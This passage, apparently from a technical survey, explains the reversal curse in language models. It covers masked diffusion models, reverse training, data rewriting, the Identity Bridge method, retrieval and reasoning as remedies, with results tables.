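Training with random masking rates also works in large models that generate text. A masked diffusion model starts from a fully hidden answer and fills it in over several steps. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA, and tested it on 496 pairs of lines from Chinese poems. It supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 75.9% and 38.0%. LLaDA was modestly better than both at recalling the previous line, but its gap between directions is small mostly because it was much worse at recalling the next one.

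In a more controlled comparison, Jeon and colleagues finetuned models on facts stated in only one order. When the facts linked parents and children, LLaDA answered 44% to 48% of the reverse questions correctly, depending on whether the parent or the child came first in training. Llama 3.1 answered 7% to 16% correctly, and two Qwen models answered no more than 3%. On a third dataset of varied facts, LLaDA scored 81.5% on the reverse questions, while none of the autoregressive models exceeded 3%.

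Masking alone does not fully explain this. If training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to predict A when B comes after the blank. A reverse question asks for A when B comes before the blank. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with a one-layer model in which B contributes the following amount to the score for A:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

The term Y represents how strongly B indicates A, regardless of their positions in the text, and α is the attention from the blank at position i to B at position j. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y, and "B is [blank]" can use the same Y if the model still attends strongly enough to B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" never raises this Y, because the model predicts A before it has seen B.

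The explanation depends on how the model represents position. Many current models use position only to compute attention, which leaves Y unaffected. Older methods add position to the embedding, so B's contribution depends on its position. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in one order, changing only the position method. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, 43.1% with RoPE, the method LLaDA uses, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. A left-to-right model scored 0%. The proofs cover only one layer, but the researchers also measured the predicted effects in LLaDA.

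### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can use either way, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence in models trained with two methods, BERT's and training with masked copies. In the second method, each complete text follows a copy of itself with some words hidden, so the model must recover the hidden words while still predicting from left to right. They finetuned BERT and Gemma 3, an autoregressive model, on the celebrity data and two other datasets, and trained models from scratch on a fourth dataset, which was simple and artificial.

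They first changed the training so that it never hid the source entity, the A in "A is B". Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this, including the artificial one. Before this change, it was 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma on the celebrity data. Training must therefore make the model predict A from B, and letting it see text on both sides is not enough. On the artificial dataset, BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when both A and B were among the words it could hide.

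They then compared the models' internal states when answering a forward question and its reverse, and found that the states were far apart. A linear probe also could not reliably distinguish the shift in state between a fact and its reverse from the shift between that fact and certain other facts. After training with masked copies, the probe could not separate reversals even from shifts to unrelated facts. After BERT's kind of training, it could not separate them from shifts to other facts about the same entity. These results fit a model that stores the two directions separately better than one that stores a single shared fact, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

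The finding is compatible with the shared term described by Jeon and colleagues. That term connects two positions of the blank, but the model predicts A from B in both cases. Predicting B from A uses a different term. In the toy model, masking would fill in the score in row B, column A, as well as the one in row A, column B, but the two would stay separate. Wang and Sun similarly criticize training changes that add the reverse direction, because these changes improve the answers but do not make the model store a fact as one piece.

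### When the reverse is not true

Swapping A and B does not always give a valid statement. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice, and if Mary is Tom's mother, then Tom is Mary's son, not her mother. Jeon and colleagues therefore define reversal using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹, the relation that makes the reversed statement true. A model that learns "A R B" should be able to answer questions about "B R⁻¹ A". Their analysis does not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when a stronger link from B to A leads to false conclusions.

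For the same reason, a training objective that treated both orders alike could cause errors. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns "John is tall" and then produces "tall is John".

Kitouni and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake with chains of three entities, A, B and C, where each has a one-way relation to the next. Asked about B, the model must give C in one direction and A in the other, so it can't succeed by assuming that every relation is symmetric. A left-to-right model that also trained on texts with the entities swapped, without a marker showing the swap, confused the two directions 44% of the time. The model trained with random masking rates answered every question correctly in both directions.

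## Reverse training and other remedies

If a model can answer only in the order of its training text, one remedy is to give it the text in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), all at Meta's FAIR laboratory, turned this into a general method in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. It works on any text and has four steps:

1. Split each training text into units, such as words or names.
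2. Reverse the order of the units, but keep the order inside each unit.
3. Shuffle the reversed texts in with the originals.
4. Train the model on all of them with ordinary next-token prediction.

The versions differ in how they choose the units. Here they are for one short sentence about Anya Briar Forger:

| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| Original | Anya Briar Forger worked for Meta Platforms. |
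| Word reversal | . Platforms Meta for worked Forger Briar Anya |
| Entity-preserving reversal | . Meta Platforms for worked Anya Briar Forger |
| Random-segment reversal | / Platforms. / for Meta / Anya Briar Forger worked |

Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find the names, which random-segment reversal doesn't need. Random-segment reversal cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to k tokens, and makes new cuts each time the text appears in training. Each slash in the table stands for a special marker at the start of a piece.

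The probability of a whole text, like that of a pair of items, can be written in two ways:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

Ordinary training fits only the left-to-right product of token probabilities. Reverse training also fits the right-to-left product, or a version of it with units larger than tokens. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language. The model can easily distinguish the two languages, so learning one should not interfere with learning the other.

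### Why the choice of units matters

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 pairs of invented entities with names like "a12 a64". The training data stated every pair in one direction ("a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42") and half of the pairs in the other direction as well ("b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64"). The test asked for the missing half. These are the percentages of correct answers for names of different lengths:

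| Training | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random segments, up to 2 words | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Random segments, up to 5 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The standard model was trained on five thousand pairs stated in both directions but did not learn a rule that it could apply to the rest. Word reversal puts the second entity before the first, but it also reverses the order of the words in each name. The model then has to convert the reversed name into the normal one, which gets harder as names get longer.

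The next test used the bioS biographies, with five shuffled rewordings per person and mixed training. Golovneva and colleagues asked for the full names of held-out people, and got these percentages:

| Training on bioS | All six attributes | University, major, employer, birth city | University, major, employer | Birth date alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word reversal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
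| Entity-preserving reversal | 99.0 | 98.8 | 87.8 | 0.0 |
| Random segments, up to 25 tokens | 99.8 | 98.5 | 80.7 | 0.0 |

Mixed training accounts for part of this success. When the questions came only after pretraining, entity-preserving reversal scored 83.9% with all six attributes and 23.9% with three.

The ranking flipped when the question asked for the last name alone. Given all six attributes, word reversal scored 99.3% and entity-preserving reversal scored 0.3%. Word reversal puts "Forger" right after the attributes, while entity-preserving reversal puts "Anya" there. A model that has learned to produce the name starting with the first name cannot skip to the last name. Part 3.2 found the same problem with dates. In the example on Allen-Zhu and Li's slides, a model that could give full birth dates perfectly was right about the year alone only 20% of the time.

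The 0% for birth dates is a real failure, since a perfect lookup table would score about 52%. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all six attributes, so the model can predict it from their combination without learning to link it to the birth date alone. Shuffling the sentences doesn't help, because the name still comes after all six. Part 3.1's probes showed the same storage problem in the other direction, with employers.

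### Reversing invented celebrities

Golovneva and colleagues also finetuned Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on reverse questions:

| Finetuning | Name came first, question asks for name | Description came first, question asks for description |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
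| Random segments, up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact but scrambles descriptions, so it helps only when the answer is a name. Reversal with random segments can keep a description whole if the segments are long enough. In a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on descriptions was 10.7% with segments of up to 5 tokens, 33.7% with up to 10, 70.7% with up to 25, and 67.3% with up to 50.

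Golovneva and colleagues finetuned a reverse-pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model on the celebrity facts in the usual forward order. It scored 0.0% on names and 0.3% on descriptions, so reverse pretraining had not taught it to reverse new facts. Reverse training works by showing the model each fact in the other order. This agrees with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model must be trained to predict A from B before it can answer with A.

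### Benefits and costs in pretraining

Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in pretraining, on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The reverse-trained models processed 1 trillion tokens in each direction. One standard model used the same amount of computation to process 2 trillion tokens, all forward. Another trained on the same 1 trillion tokens as the reverse-trained models, with half the computation.

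In the reversal test, the model had to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent. It succeeded if any of ten sampled answers was right. The last column is an average over nine standard benchmarks of abilities such as reading and common sense.

| Pretraining | Parent to celebrity, ten tries | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal computation | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Standard, equal data | 3.2% | 47.5 |
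| Reverse, words and some whole entities | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Reverse, random segments | 6.6% | 48.8 |

The model that did best on the reversal test used word reversal for 95% of its reversed text and entity-preserving reversal for only 5%, because finding names in a trillion tokens takes a lot of computation. It scored 10.4%, a clear improvement, but still failed on about nine questions in ten, even with ten tries at each. Accuracy was still rising when training ended.

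With the same amount of computation, reverse training lowers benchmark scores by 0.6 points when it uses random segments and by 1.8 points in the other version. With the same amount of data, the random-segment version raises scores by 1.3 points. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who is running out of text but still has spare computing power.

### Rewriting and reordering the data

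Part 3.2 suggests that a more natural way to add the missing order is to have a language model rewrite documents so that facts appear in reverse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to draw conclusions by combining each document with the others. They then added the results to the finetuning data for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

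The test on invented celebrities compared the probabilities of four names after a description. Ordinary finetuning scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce. Finetuning on the expanded data brought accuracy close to 100%. Accuracy improved because a model had already reversed each fact with the fact in its context, so the finetuned model only had to learn the result.

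Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception to the curse. On a dataset about a hierarchy of categories, ordinary finetuning did better than chance on reversals. They suggest that related facts can help. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may more readily infer that eagles are birds if it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. The model may be relying on association more than on reversing the original statement.

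Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, reorder meaningful chunks of text. Like reverse training, this shows the model being trained the reverse order. According to Golovneva and colleagues, a language model first divides each sentence into chunks, which can be names or phrases, and finetuning then uses versions with the chunks shuffled or reversed. This avoids cutting at random, but the chunks depend on the model that makes them and on its prompt. Golovneva and colleagues also question whether the method would work on long pretraining documents.

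### Identity Bridge

A method from February 2026 comes closer to teaching reversal itself. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* adds statements to the training data that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements contain no new facts, and the training data never states the facts in reverse order.

The paper proves that such statements can produce reversal in a one-layer transformer. The proof treats the weights as a matrix of scores between entities. Many matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends toward one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size equal to the sum of the matrix's singular values.

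A simplified example with one couple shows why this matters. Let the columns stand for the entity in the question, Alice or Bob, and the rows for the answer, in the same order:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The fact that Alice's husband is Bob sets the lower-left score to 1. The identity statements set the two diagonal scores to 1. Nothing in the data sets x, the score for answering "Alice" to a question about Bob. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is

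$$\lVert W\rVert_*=\sqrt{x^2-2x+5}$$

The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the matrix with the smallest norm includes the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the diagonal scores can be 0. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reversal curse remains.

According to the theorem, training with identity statements makes the correct answer to every reverse question score higher than any other entity. The theorem assumes that the model gives equal attention to the entity and the relation, that each entity has its own separate embedding, and that the embedding of "wife" is the exact opposite of the embedding of "husband". The last assumption builds the inverse relation into the model from the start, which the paper justifies as a simplified picture of what pretraining teaches.

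In a practical test, the researchers finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 random pairs of names, once as husbands and wives and once as parents and children. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from about 0% to about 50% in both cases. The simple statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work here. The successful version used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated each forward fact six times.

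Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. It was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long. The model tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

No training text leads from Bob to Alice, so the model is reversing the pairs it gets right, which are about half of the total. This is a counterexample to Part 3.2's claim that inverse search is impossible unless the training data contains the reverse order. The counterexample is narrow because whoever prepares the data has to anticipate the reverse question and write a matching identity statement for each fact.

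### Retrieval and facts in the prompt

The first remedy Allen-Zhu and Li list is retrieval-augmented generation, which doesn't change the model's training. A search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. This avoids the reversal curse, as Berglund and colleagues showed with single facts. When Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues put the entire set of celebrity descriptions in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the reverse questions almost perfectly.

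*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval with small models trained from scratch. The training data contained 20,000 forward statements and the reversals of all but 200. The model without retrieval scored close to zero on those 200, despite having seen the other 19,800 reversals. A model given the relevant forward statement, mixed with irrelevant texts, answered the same questions very well.

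The model first had to learn how to use retrieved statements. One training text in eight contained a fact and its reversal together, and when the researchers removed these texts, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12%. They also made sure that retrieval found the right statement every time, so the experiment shows how well a model can use a successful search, not how often a real search would succeed. When search works, its advantage over rewriting the data is that nobody has to predict which questions people will ask.

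### The Bible and chain of thought

Allen-Zhu and Li found one text, the Bible, that GPT-4 could search backward. Given a verse, it could often supply the previous one by writing out intermediate steps. It first gave the verse's number, such as 9:5, then subtracted one to get 9:4, and recalled the verse with that number.

Each step uses a direction the model has learned. Web pages sometimes put the number before the verse and sometimes after it, so the model can go from verse to number and from number to verse. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore do not count this as true inverse search. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that a model could use the same steps on them. Most facts, including those in the biographies of Anya and the others, have no such numbering, so the model has no number to count back from.

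### Reverse questions on recent models

Newer models write out reasoning before many of their answers, and this narrows the gap between forward and reverse questions. In a February 2026 study, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without reasoning. They defined the forward direction of each fact by its order in the Wikipedia article. Without reasoning, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on forward questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning raised forward recall by 12 points and reverse recall by 19, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

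As with GPT-4's correct answers in 2023, the 74% may reflect facts that also appear in the other order elsewhere in the training data.

When Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, as with the multiple-choice results of Lin and colleagues, a model could also answer reverse questions correctly by checking each option in the forward direction.

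Reasoning may let a model do the same without a list, by thinking of candidates and checking them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning about simple factual questions often includes lists of possible answers, along with related facts. They did not test reverse questions separately, but they identified two ways reasoning helps recall.

Reasoning helps partly by giving the model extra computation. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Reasoning also helps by producing related facts. The researchers extracted these facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of full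 reasoning.

The related facts come from the model's own memory, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with web searches and found that answers were much more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact. Favoring answers whose reasoning had none improved accuracy, but this requires a reliable way to check the facts.
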